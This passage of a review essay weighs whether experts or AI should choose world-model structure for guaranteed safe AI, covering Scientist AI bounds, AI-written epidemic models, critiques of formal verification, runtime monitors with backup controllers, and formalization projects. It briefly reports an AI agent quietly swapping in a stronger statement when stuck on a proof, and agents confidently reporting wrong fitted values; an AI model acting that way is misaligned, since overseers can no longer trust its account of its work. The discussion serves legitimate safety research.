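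probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If the possible Predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training begins. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on an informal argument that C and R are small.

For R, the argument is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that screens a chatbot's replies and would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 makes all 10,000. They present this as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence, but the share is so small almost entirely because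 the example does. If a single false belief about how people respond to the chatbot caused all the errors, the share of Predictors making them all could be close to 1%.

The theory also assumes that the system can express a correct causal model, that the data are informative and nobody chose them maliciously, and that the system understands statements as people mean them. It specifies what separating facts from claims must achieve, but gives no algorithm for doing so and leaves experiments to future work. Red-teaming could show that R is too large but could not certify that it is small.

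The most important limit on letting AI choose the structure is that the theorem measures safety against the ideal Bayesian distribution, not the real world. If the data contain no evidence that severity depends on age, even a perfectly honest Predictor could underestimate the number of patients. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not establish whether the distribution accounts for the relevant hazards. People would still specify the harm and the thresholds, but they would have less opportunity to notice a missing mechanism than in Dalrymple's workflow.

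### Good forecasts and useful models

Aygün and colleagues tested AI-written models on a real epidemic. In their system, ERA, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, and a search algorithm chooses which version to work on next. One task was to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories for the current week and the next three. They compared the forecasts with those of the CovidHub ensemble, which combines forecasts from dozens of expert teams and had long been the leading benchmark.

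Over the 2024–25 season, ERA had an average error score of 26, against 29 for the ensemble (lower is better). ERA's forecasts were retrospective, whereas the expert teams submitted theirs during the season. In another comparison, covering three weeks, 14 strategies written by ERA beat the ensemble. Ten of them were hybrids of existing methods, and the two most common components were a model based on historical averages and one that extrapolates from recent values.

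Neither of these ingredients contains a transmission rate, so the city can't use either to predict what would happen if it closed the schools. A purely predictive model could even mislead the city. If officials usually close schools when infections are rising, closures will tend to precede full hospitals in the data, and the model could use them as a warning sign whether or not they help. Aygün and colleagues themselves distinguish optimising predictions from discovering causal mechanisms. ERA is good evidence that AI can choose a structure for forecasting, but a safety case needs a structure that remains valid when the AI system intervenes.

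*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) directly tested predictions about interventions. A language model proposes structures, Bayesian methods weight them, and the system chooses a next experiment for which the leading candidates predict different results. If the candidates predict badly, the system asks the language model for new ones. In one test, it had to learn how 30 simulated diabetes patients respond to food and insulin. It began with two six-hour episodes for each patient, chose four more, and then predicted blood glucose under 12 interventions it had not seen. It needed fewer experiments to learn than standard statistical methods or the same language model predicting directly from the data.

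This is closer to what a safety case needs, but a model with the wrong structure can still predict accurately. In one of Murphy's simulated chemical reactions, the system had found the true law after 15 experiments but had multiplied it by three extra factors. One of these was for acidity, which did not affect the true rate. The resulting law still passed the accuracy test, with an error of 0.033 against a limit of 0.05. Someone using it to design a safety control might try to slow the reaction by changing the acidity.

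Murphy's system did not have to invent every structure, because it started with nine standard mechanisms in the chemistry test and four simple models in the diabetes test. Both tests also used simulators, so the answer was something a modeller had already managed to express, which may not be true of a new disease. Other benchmarks of this type have the same limitation. In *BoxingGym* (2025), for example, each environment is a probabilistic model that somebody wrote. Murphy does not claim to have identified the true causes, and notes that different mechanisms can give similar predictions even under intervention.

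Choosing informative experiments is a separate skill, and AI has already outperformed experts at it in one comparison. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. A researcher, human or AI, proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent carried them out for everyone. At least two of the 24 recruited experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that benchmark (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

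The argument that experts should choose the structure because they have better scientific judgement is weakening quickly. But each TasteVal problem came with a score that showed whether an idea had worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the earlier Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human benchmark. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had worked with the score, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare under equal conditions. Still, a city has no score for how its model would perform under an untried policy.

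TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. The strongest human researchers measured how much their results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either, so this is weak evidence for keeping experts in charge of invention.

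### Can reviewers understand a structure they did not choose?

A reviewer who receives a finished model from an AI doesn't know why each term is there or which alternatives were rejected, as an epidemiologist who built the model herself would. The reviewer may approve it because it looks reasonable and predicts well. This objection to letting AI choose the structure matters more as AI gets better at modelling, since its structures may draw on more fields than any one reviewer knows.

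Supporters reply that developers can make readability a condition of the search. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that a system can translate into natural language and back with little error. Li and colleagues tried the simpler method of asking GPT-4 for a readable model. They gave it a model of predators and prey that included a neural network as an unexplained correction. Without further instructions, GPT-4 kept the correction and adjusted its size. When they asked for a model that an ecologist could interpret, it used the network to describe how the time a predator spends handling its prey depends on the number of prey. Both versions predicted better than the standard equations. In the second version, an ecologist could plot the handling time and judge whether it made sense, although the network itself remained opaque.

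A reviewer who can read the code can also check whether a better score reflects a real feature of the data or an adaptation to the test set, as *AutoStan* points out. Scientist AI offers less to inspect, because its explanations cover only the statements the Explainer produces. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could contain knowledge that it cannot express in words, and say they have only partly solved this problem.

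People can read a text easily and still not see what follows from it. If the epidemic equations were translated into English and back, the division by N would still be missing, and a tired reviewer could overlook the error in either version. How often reviewers catch such errors has to be measured, for models written by people as well as by AI.

Human behaviour is the hardest case. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of it could be both readable and highly accurate. They propose treating it as Knightian uncertainty, using a range of possible behaviour instead of a single prediction. For the school closures, the model might assume that contact between children and adults rises by between zero and 50%. That assumption is easy to understand, but with the transmission rates used earlier, the number of infections would multiply by between 1.75 and 2.14 in each round, compared with 2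 if the schools stayed open. The verifier could not certify that closing schools helps until somebody justified a narrower range.

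## The case that neither arrangement gives a real-world guarantee

Both proposals assume that a person or an AI can choose a model structure good enough to support a guarantee. Several critics doubt this, at least for the parts of the world where AI could do the most harm. If they are right, it matters much less who does which task. Translating a wrong structure perfectly won't fix it, and neither will more data. A hundred times as many measurements make the error bars on a fitted number about ten times narrower, but the estimate may still settle on the wrong value.

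The fullest critique is Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is shorter and blunter, although Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains a software-testing tool that about a million developers use. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), which Nora Ammann wrote before taking over Safeguarded AI, replies to both critics. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also replied to them in forum comments.

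### Incomplete rules

Formal verification derives conclusions from a complete set of rules. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to such a set, and that human society looks even harder to model. To decide whether a chatbot's reply will mislead people, a modeller would need to know who will read it and where they will repost it, because even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

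Dickson uses the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 to show what formal verification can do. Engineers used it to check the onboard software for bugs, but they proved nothing about the descent, or even about hardware faults such as a bad transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

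The longest argument concerns machines that synthesise DNA. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark had proposed that such machines come with a proof that they cannot make dangerous sequences. Dickson took this to require simulating a virus in a whole human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds said the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

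Ammann replies that a safety proof can address a much smaller question. A virus has to enter a human cell to infect it, so a modeller could compare each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, simulating only a tiny patch of membrane each time. If no pair could let the virus in, it cannot infect anyone. This model is a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows for everything that could happen and some things that couldn't. A safety check based on it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

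Ammann's example suits the division of labour well. A biologist supplies the fact that infection requires entry into a cell, and a machine works through the pairs. But the model covers only one route to harm. Even flawless calculations about surface proteins would miss another that Dickson had already mentioned, in which somebody uses gene-editing tools to insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

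Omohundro gave a simpler answer in a comment under Ammann's response. He said a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would refuse all others; the machine was never meant to work out which sequences are safe. This answers most of the objection, but it also makes the guarantee much narrower. The proof shows only that the machine follows the list, and people still have to get the list right.

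Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, both of which must then be trusted too.

### Rules that have worked so far

Omohundro disputes the premise that the rules are missing, arguing that the best theories in physics already cover everything in everyday life and that every branch of engineering has models built on them. A reader objected that nobody derives the freezing of water from quantum theory without help from measurements. Engineers use one set of simplifications for optical fibres and another for friction, and they overbuild to allow for what they have left out. The choice of simplifications matters more for a world model than whether the basic laws are complete, because it determines the model's structure.

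Bridges are Omohundro's best example. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but fewer than 0.4% collapsed per decade once engineers understood the theory better. If an AI designed a bridge, Lean could check that the design followed the engineers' rules.

But those rules have worked for people who wanted their bridges to stand. A critic in the same discussion was confident of being able to follow modern design principles and still build a bridge that fell down. Omohundro agreed that current practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and wants proofs that cover every action open to a specified class of them, though somebody would still have to specify that class. An expert's model may have an excellent record in ordinary use and still fail once an AI searches it for loopholes, so the record is weaker evidence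 for safety than it looks.

### Unknown starting points

A model also needs a starting point, and Dickson doubts that anyone can measure it well enough. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain would produce about a million times as much. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this in a footnote, where they say that even perfect physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells.

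Ammann replies that only exact predictions need exact starting conditions. For safety, it is often enough to know that a quantity will stay below some value. Suppose nobody knows how many people in the city are already immune to the disease. If a fifth are, the susceptible share starts at 0.8 instead of 1, and the same calculation as before gives a peak of 6.5%, or 65,000 people, instead of 153,000. A modeller can therefore assume that nobody is immune and, without testing anyone for immunity, get a limit that holds whatever the true figure is.

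This works only when the modeller knows which error is the cautious one and can tolerate making it. For the school closures, a believable range of possible behaviour was too wide to certify anything. A commenter under Ammann's response, who had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible.

Dalrymple shares some of this worry. Writing as davidad in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, he said the most likely failure was paralysis, where the AI system does nothing at all. He thought people could still specify some valuable tasks without causing this. For example, robots could install solar panels without hurting animals or permanently altering existing structures, and talk to people only from a fixed script.

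### The objection that the problem has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds says the framework leaves the safety problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit". The developers must now convince everyone that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing the dangers and explaining why each one would or wouldn't be a problem.

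Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method rests on assumptions and that they at least write theirs down. They also argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method. Finally, they point out that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably. Such an AI would have to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible.

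The argument from dangerous AI doesn't help the experts much. The AI's knowledge could be stored in a network that nobody can read, which would be a reason to let AI build the model but not to think people could audit it. A proof of safety also has to cover every plan that would work, even though an attacker needs only one.

Threat modelling also has a weakness, because it relies on experts who can forget the same things. In the city example, both methods need somebody to ask where the children go when the schools close, but only the equations show how much the answer matters. Hatfield-Dodds's advice seems right unless the consequences are still unclear after somebody has named the danger, in which case a formal model is worth the effort.

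### Long horizons

Dalrymple and colleagues give a guarantee of (1 − ε)^n for an imperfect model, where n is the number of steps and ε is the maximum chance of an error at any one step. The formula multiplies the chances that the model stays right at each step, so even small chances of error add up quickly.

| Chance of model error per step (ε) | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
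| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.00001 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

A model that is 99.9% reliable at each step supports only about a 37% guarantee of safe behaviour over 1,000 steps. This figure is a minimum because the AI system may behave safely even when the model is wrong, though the proof then gives no reason to expect it.

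To get back to 99% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in 100,000. Testing alone could hardly establish an error rate that low. For 95% confidence, the model would have to get about 300,000 observed steps in a row right, which would take about 820 years if each step were a day. Experts can argue for a low ε from theory instead, but their estimate is only as reliable as their understanding of the system. Guaranteed safe AI was meant to avoid relying on tests that cover too few conditions, but establishing ε raises the same difficulty.

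The formula also treats error as a new risk at every step, but a model with the wrong structure is usually wrong from the start. If there is a 10% chance that the epidemic model omits something decisive, such as variation in susceptibility, the guarantee cannot exceed 90%, even for a single step. Shorter horizons reduce the risk that the world drifts away from the model, but not the risk that the model was wrong to begin with.

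Ammann accepts that guarantees may cover only short periods but argues they would still be useful. An AI system could shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again. In one design, a capable AI controls the system while a simpler backup controller stands by. The verifier only has to show that, over the next couple of steps, the backup could still bring the system to safety. If the verifier can't show this, the backup takes over.

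Working in short blocks improves the overall guarantee only if errors are noticed. Otherwise, a hundred blocks of ten steps, each with a 99% guarantee, still give a 37% guarantee over all 1,000 steps. If a monitor caught 99% of model failures in time for the backup to take over, the effective ε would fall from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the guarantee over 1,000 steps would rise to 99%.

That is plausible for machines with a safe state to return to. It is less plausible for the city, because infections there at first multiply about sevenfold in ten days and hospital admissions lag behind them. There might be no safe policy left by the time a monitor raised the alarm.

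The commenter who had been at the workshop liked the idea of monitoring but thought it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is too harsh, since it makes sense to back up even a component that is very likely to work. But the guarantee then depends on the monitor and the backup as well as the proof.

### Cost and missing prototypes

Readers of Kolly and Segerie worried more about whether building the model was practical. One found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy to build as the Large Hadron Collider. This reader proposed a robot factory as a test case, and thought the AI would not be much use if the method could not prove a factory safe.

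Another reader considered a much more modest goal, a screen that reliably shows which program a computer is running, and asked whether the world model would have to contain every undiscovered security flaw that an AI could use to tamper with the screen. Someone in the discussion answered that the system could reject any action that can't be shown to be harmless using the model. Nobody would then have to list the flaws, but the system might also reject most useful work.

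The lack of prototypes bothered supporters too. Kolly and Segerie knew of no simulation that used the plan's mathematics of sets of distributions. About two years later, one of them wrote that the lack of prototypes was the biggest obstacle to recommending such plans to policymakers, and regretted that nobody had built even the "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" their post had mentioned. A reader who had studied the mathematics for half a year replied that the phrase made no sense, and that Vanessa Kosoy, who helped create the theory, could not guess its meaning either. ARIA later invited proposals for small prototypes in settings such as Atari games.

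Dalrymple put the chance that the Open Agency Architecture would work in time at about 30%, and added that he would love humanity to have a more feasible plan.

### Where the two sides agree

In response, Ammann claims much less than Dickson attributed to the field, and does not promise certainty or a solution to every risk from AI. Ammann recommends the approach for largely the same well-understood systems that meet Dalrymple's criteria, and agrees that the approach is a poor way to build safe chatbots because natural language is too open-ended to specify.

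| What somebody would guarantee | Supporters | Critics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software does what its specification says | Attainable | Attainable |
| A DNA synthesiser makes only sequences on an approved list | Attainable | Dickson doubts that buyers could confirm that the machine matches the proof |
| A particular virus cannot infect people | Ammann thinks AI could bring this within reach | Far beyond current science |
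| A power grid stays within safe limits | Ammann considers this a good fit | By Dickson's general argument, only an approximation over short periods |
| A chatbot never misleads anyone | Out of reach | Out of reach |

The two sides agree about software more than the tone of the debate suggests, and Safeguarded AI's move into cybersecurity brought the programme into an area where they agree. They still disagree about how much verified software would do for AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't see it as a substitute for working on AI safety directly. Ammann thinks that securing power, water and transport systems would greatly reduce the damage a rogue AI could do.

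Even software guarantees have limits. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but one of Dickson's readers pointed out that it is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server, because the model would have to include that server too.

The word "guaranteed" has become harder to defend. Joe Collman, in an exchange with davidad, noted that a specification limited to a fixed period seems to leave everything afterwards unprotected. One researcher who works on the approach conceded, in a comment under Ammann's response, that the name is a misnomer if the method is one layer of defence among several. The commenter from the workshop complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood systems when asked whether the method is feasible, but about the dangers of general AI when asked why it matters. Ammann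 answers that many narrow applications could together provide wide protection, but nobody has yet shown this in practice.

Dickson's prediction about how much AI would help has held up worst. He accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, but predicted that major help with modelling would come only with superintelligence, if at all. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent analysed three earlier experiments with little human intervention, though experts still had to verify its work. The agent found equations and plausible parameter ranges in the literature, wrote and fitted the simulations, and changed its approach when the results made no physical sense.

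*SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tested what AI agents do when a simulator's structure is wrong and nobody tells them. Each agent received a simulator of heat flowing through a sample and had to report properties such as conductivity, with 95% intervals. Some simulators left out real physics, such as a glued joint or heat escaping through the sides. Agents that failed typically fitted the faulty simulator anyway and reported wrong values with confidence. When physics was missing, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings, and older models did not recover at all.

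The successful models worked out where the simulator was accurate and took this into account in their estimates. So the best AI systems can now detect some structural errors that would ruin a fit, which is more than Dickson expected. But they had a sample they could measure, and a city can't go through a trial epidemic to find out where its model fails.

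## Whether choosing a model can be separated from translating and fitting it

Statisticians usually go back and revise their choice of model after fitting it. George Box described modelling as a cycle, which David Blei later named Box's loop, according to *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025). *Edward* (2016), a paper about modelling software named after Box, sets out the steps. The modeller builds a model, uses it to draw conclusions from the data, criticises it, revises it and repeats the cycle. The proposal that experts choose a model's structure and AI does the rest assumes instead that the choosing can finish before the translating and fitting begin.

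Modellers often criticise a fitted model by simulating many datasets from it and looking for ways in which the real data stand out. *Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan* (2020) recommends criticising the model before fitting it, checking afterwards that the calculation worked, and then criticising the fitted model itself. A problem at any of these points can send the modeller back to an earlier step.

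Suppose that infections in the city at first grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, as the basic model with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 predicts, but that the growth rate halves to 0.1 when only 2% of people have caught the disease. In the model, the growth rate is βs − γ, where s is the susceptible share, so it should have fallen only to 0.192. Fitting software can still match both observations by solving β − γ = 0.2 and 0.98β − γ = 0.1. This gives β = 5 and γ = 4.8, which would mean that people stay infectious for an average of five hours.

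An epidemiologist would conclude that the model's structure is wrong. People may have become more cautious, the most susceptible may have caught the disease first, or the laboratories may have run out of tests. If caution slowed infections, they could surge again once people relax, but if tests ran out, infections may not have slowed at all. Each explanation needs different equations, so after seeing the fit, the expert has to revisit a choice that was supposed to be finished.

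AI can do some of the criticism. *auto-psych* (2026) describes an automated modelling system for psychology in which one agent's only job is to find where the current best model fails to reproduce the human data. The agent must commit to its tests before running them, which makes it harder to pick out chance discrepancies afterwards. The type of test matters, though. In one of the systems that Murphy built for comparison, the AI proposing the next model receives the current formula and its typical error. That error would be zero for the model with the five-hour infection, because it fits the two growth rates exactly, so a person or an AI would need to know how long people stay ill to recognise that the model is wrong.

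### What early case counts leave open

Sometimes a model fits well with reasonable values, but the data still aren't enough to answer the question. Early in an outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at the rate β − γ. Early case counts therefore give only the difference between the two rates, while the height of the epidemic depends on their ratio, R0 = β/γ. Every row below has the same early growth rate of 0.1 a day, which doubles infections about once a week.

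| β | γ | Average infectious period | Immune at the start | R0 | Peak infected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 5 days | Nobody | 1.5 | 6.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 days | Nobody | 2 | 15.3% |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 20 days | Nobody | 3 | 30.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 days | 25% | 2 | 4.7% |

If 100 people are infected at the start and nobody is immune, the numbers infected after 30 days with R0 = 1.5 and R0 = 2 differ by less than 1%, which is much smaller than the noise in real case counts. Infections peak at 63,000 and 153,000 people respectively, both within the hospital limit of 160,000. With R0 = 3, the peak is 300,000, nearly twice the limit.

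Counting cases more completely would not solve the problem. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020) shows that the growth rate is the same whatever share of infections doctors detect, as long as that share stays constant. Waiting for more data helps, but perhaps less than expected. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) examines the case in which the number of people susceptible at the start is unknown, and finds that the counts do little more to narrow down β even when infections begin to level off.

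*Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (2021) finds that information about β or γ from another source can greatly improve the estimates. If patient records show that people are infectious for about ten days, then γ is about 0.1 and β must be about 0.2. But deciding which records measure γ requires a view of how the disease spreads. Hospital patients may be ill for longer than people who never see a doctor, and someone who stays at home after three days may infect nobody for the other seven. For a new disease the records may not exist, and *Epidemic modelling* (2008) notes that modellers rarely know its infectious period.

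The same difficulty arose during the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. People who die of Ebola can still infect others, especially at funerals. Weitz and Dushoff (2014), in *Post-death Transmission of Ebola*, fitted models with and without this route to case counts from Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Models with very different shares of transmission from the dead fitted the counts equally well. The estimated R0 rose with that share, so leaving the route out made the disease look less contagious than it was.

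The evidence for including transmission from the dead came from interviews. Of 701 patients whose contacts health workers had traced, 67 reported contact with somebody who had died of Ebola but with no living patient, and another 148 reported both. Weitz and Dushoff took this as consistent with 10% to 30% of infections coming from the dead. They estimated that preventing these infections, for example with trained burial teams, would lower R0 by between about 0.2 and 1. A model without transmission from the dead could not have represented this policy. An AI system given that simpler model and the case counts could have fitted the model well, with no sign in the result that a route of transmission was missing.

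### What formalizing does to a plan

Large formalization projects in mathematics are probably the best record of what happens when some people write a plan and others translate it. The plan, called a blueprint, sets out the definitions and steps in ordinary mathematical language and links them to the Lean code.

The separation can work very well. Terence Tao, who led a project to formalize a proof of the polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture, found it remarkable how much "decoupling" a blueprint allows. Contributors could prove one step without understanding the whole argument, and mathematicians who understood the argument could improve the blueprint without knowing much Lean. But the proof was short and elementary enough that Tao could write the blueprint before most of the code was written. For larger projects, Tao (2023) expected work on the blueprint and the code to proceed in parallel.

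The Liquid Tensor Experiment was a larger project, in which about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists verified a theorem by Peter Scholze and Dustin Clausen, finishing in July 2022. Partway through, they had to broaden their working definition of Ext, one of the central concepts, because it applied only to single objects and they needed it for sequences of objects. Commelin and Topaz (2023), who led the project, explain in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* how it limited the effects of such changes. Most contributors used only a short list of agreed properties of Ext. Work that relied only on those properties remained valid after the change, and Lean flagged the rest.

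A safety team could organise a world model in the same way. In the city, the hospital part of the model might use only the total number of infected people. The team could then replace the three epidemic equations with a version that has age groups, without changing the hospital part. But if older people need beds more often, the total is no longer enough, and somebody has to change what passes between the two parts. The team may discover that it has to make this further structural choice only when it connects the parts.

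*Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) describes the formalization of a famous theorem about Fourier series, with people writing nearly all the code. Many volunteers lacked the expertise to fill in steps that specialists leave out, so the mathematicians wrote a much more detailed blueprint before work began. They still modified it as needed during the formalization. The team also had to choose which version of the theorem to formalize. Carleson proved it for all square-integrable functions, but the team formalized the classical version, which covers only continuous ones. Becker and colleagues say so, but someone who saw only the theorem's name in a list of verified results would probably assume the broader version.

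AI did much more of the work in a proof about the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions. Maryna Viazovska's original paper did not specify the path of integration for certain integrals, because the result is the same for any suitable path. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, had to pick one to write the definition in Lean. They chose rectangular paths because Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already had the theorem they needed for rectangles. Gauss, an AI system from Math, Inc., later used their blueprint and code to finish the main proof in five days. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the age of AI*, points out that this success built on almost two years of creative work and planning by people.

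Gauss's proof is the strongest example for the proposed division of labour, because people settled the definitions and AI did a very large amount of work from them. In 2026, people were still checking how closely the proof follows the intended argument. Any difference matters little for the truth of the theorem, but a world model has to describe the intended mechanism.

*Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that was helping to formalize a proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets containing a line segment in every direction. When the agent could not prove one step, it substituted a stronger statement that was not provable either, and a mathematician caught the change. In another case, a formal statement assumed that two shapes were equal when they never can be. An agent proved it easily, because anything follows from an impossible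 condition. Asher and colleagues now consider a separately maintained blueprint, or plan of the proof, a bottleneck because it falls out of date and restricts how agents break up a problem. They expect future plans to develop while agents write the code.

In the Liquid Tensor, Carleson and Kakeya projects, people changed a definition, a statement or the plan after formalization had begun. In the sphere-packing project, they had to settle something the original paper left open. These accounts suggest that a large plan rarely gets through formalization unchanged, but they mostly give examples, so we can't use them to estimate how many changes to expect per hundred definitions.

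### Choices hidden in ordinary wording

Commelin and Topaz list several reasons a mathematical text can be unclear to an outsider. A condition may appear only at the start of a chapter, or nowhere because everyone in the field assumes it. A term may also have changed its meaning, as with "smooth", which has a weaker meaning in one classic textbook than most mathematicians would now expect. According to *Lean Atlas* (2026), an early analysis of 150 failed AI translations found that mismatched definitions were the most common problem.

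Epidemiology has many terms like this. "Infected" might mean carrying the virus, being able to pass it on, or testing positive. People can test positive after they stop being infectious, so the choice of definition affects both γ and the number of people who count towards the hospital limit. The expert may never have noticed that the word was ambiguous.

The formal language introduces further choices. In Lean, a function must return a value for every input, so Mathlib defines any number divided by zero as zero. Suppose a safety rule treats an outbreak as harmless if R0 = β/γ is below 1. If nobody ever recovers, γ is zero and Lean calculates R0 as zero, so the rule treats a permanent infection as harmless. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (Shum, 2026) describes a milder version of this problem, which arose while formalizing a probability textbook with an AI agent. Lean accepted a definition of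 variance that omitted the conditions under which the mean and variance exist.

Mathematicians have some protection against bad translations, because a mistake that makes a theorem false usually also makes it impossible to prove, and somebody investigates. Mistakes that make the theorem too easy, such as the impossible condition in the Kakeya project, are the dangerous ones in a safety proof, because they don't block the proof and so don't prompt anyone to investigate.

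### How far experts diverge

If a model involves many small choices, two careful experts might produce quite different models from the same brief. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, tested this with 161 social scientists in 73 teams. Every team received the same survey data from 31 countries and the same hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams submitted their plans before running their models and knew they would be co-authors whatever they found.

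The 71 teams produced 1,253 models with numerical results. A little over half of the estimates showed no statistically significant effect, a quarter showed that immigration reduced support, and 17% showed that it increased support. The teams drew 89 conclusions, because some reached separate conclusions for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and judged it untestable with these data in 12. More experienced researchers did not agree with each other any more than less experienced ones did.

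Breznau and colleagues then went through every model and recorded the decisions behind it. They tried to explain the spread in the estimates using the 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, along with facts about the researchers. More than 95% of the variation remained unexplained. They attribute this to decisions so small that researchers often don't notice making them.

That may well be part of the answer, but the figure doesn't mean that unnoticed decisions caused 95% of the spread. Breznau and colleagues also simulated 2,304 analyses that presumably differed only in 23 listed decisions, yet those decisions explained only about 16% of the variation. Much of the unexplained variation could therefore come from how known decisions combine. For example, leaving out one country might matter only if the team also measures immigration in a particular way. It is hard to say how much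 of the rest comes from decisions that nobody had flagged.

In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objects that the teams were really testing several hypotheses. They could measure immigration as the number of immigrants already in a country or as the recent change in that number. "Social policies" covered six areas, including pensions, health care and housing. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer that they wanted to imitate a common situation in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. If anything, Engzell's point makes the work harder to divide. An AI system given the hypothesis "immigration reduces support for social policies" has to decide what the words mean before it can fit a model, and its answer could depend on that decision.

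Some teams in the study also made mistakes when translating their own ideas into code. They changed their results after the organisers found coding errors, or found that the code did not contain the model the team had intended.

Surveys about immigration are a hard case. Dalrymple's requirement that scientists already agree on how a system works would exclude them, and engineers modelling a power line would surely differ much less. Modelling a new disease falls somewhere in between. A city that asks only one expert for a model structure won't see how much experts differ. An AI assistant with fixed defaults could hide these differences further, because a hundred experts using it might all make the same choices without examining them.

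### Returning the choices to the expert

Supporters of the division can accept most of this and reply that the assistant should stop and ask. Shum's project shows how that might work. The textbook claimed that if a function is integrable on two neighbouring intervals, it is integrable on both together. The AI agent flagged the statement and produced a counterexample. A condition stated elsewhere in the book ruled out the counterexample, but the theorem didn't mention that condition. In Shum's workflow, the agent repairs ordinary gaps in proofs, but suspected errors in the book go to the author. If the source or the formal statement later changes, the earlier approval lapses and the review starts again.

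Better tools could also leave less to translate. Topos Institute's *CatColab* is modelling software that aims to let people describe their part of the world in plain language, diagrams or equations and then combine their descriptions. An expert who draws an arrow from one quantity to another has already specified a relationship that a sentence might leave vague.

Experts would soon stop reading if the assistant asked them about every choice, including those that make no difference, such as the integration path in the sphere-packing proof. A sensible rule would be to try each plausible reading and ask only if the answer changes the safety result. That would work for β and γ, since only some pairs keep infections within the hospital limit. But 20 choices with two options each give more than a million combinations. Testing the choices one at a time takes far fewer runs, but it misses those that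 matter only together, which may have been common in Breznau's data.

The assistant would also need to recognise several quite different situations.

| Hidden choice | Example | What the assistant would have to notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A vague term | "Infected" | Two reasonable definitions give different peaks |
| A missing condition | The theorem in Shum's textbook | The statement has a counterexample |
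| A default in the software | Division by zero | A formula has lost its usual meaning |
| A parameter that the data leave open | β and γ early in an outbreak | Very different values fit about equally well |
| A good fit for a bad reason | The five-hour infection | The fitted values conflict with what doctors know |
| Its own change to the plan | The stronger statement in the Kakeya project | The new statement differs in meaning from the approved one |
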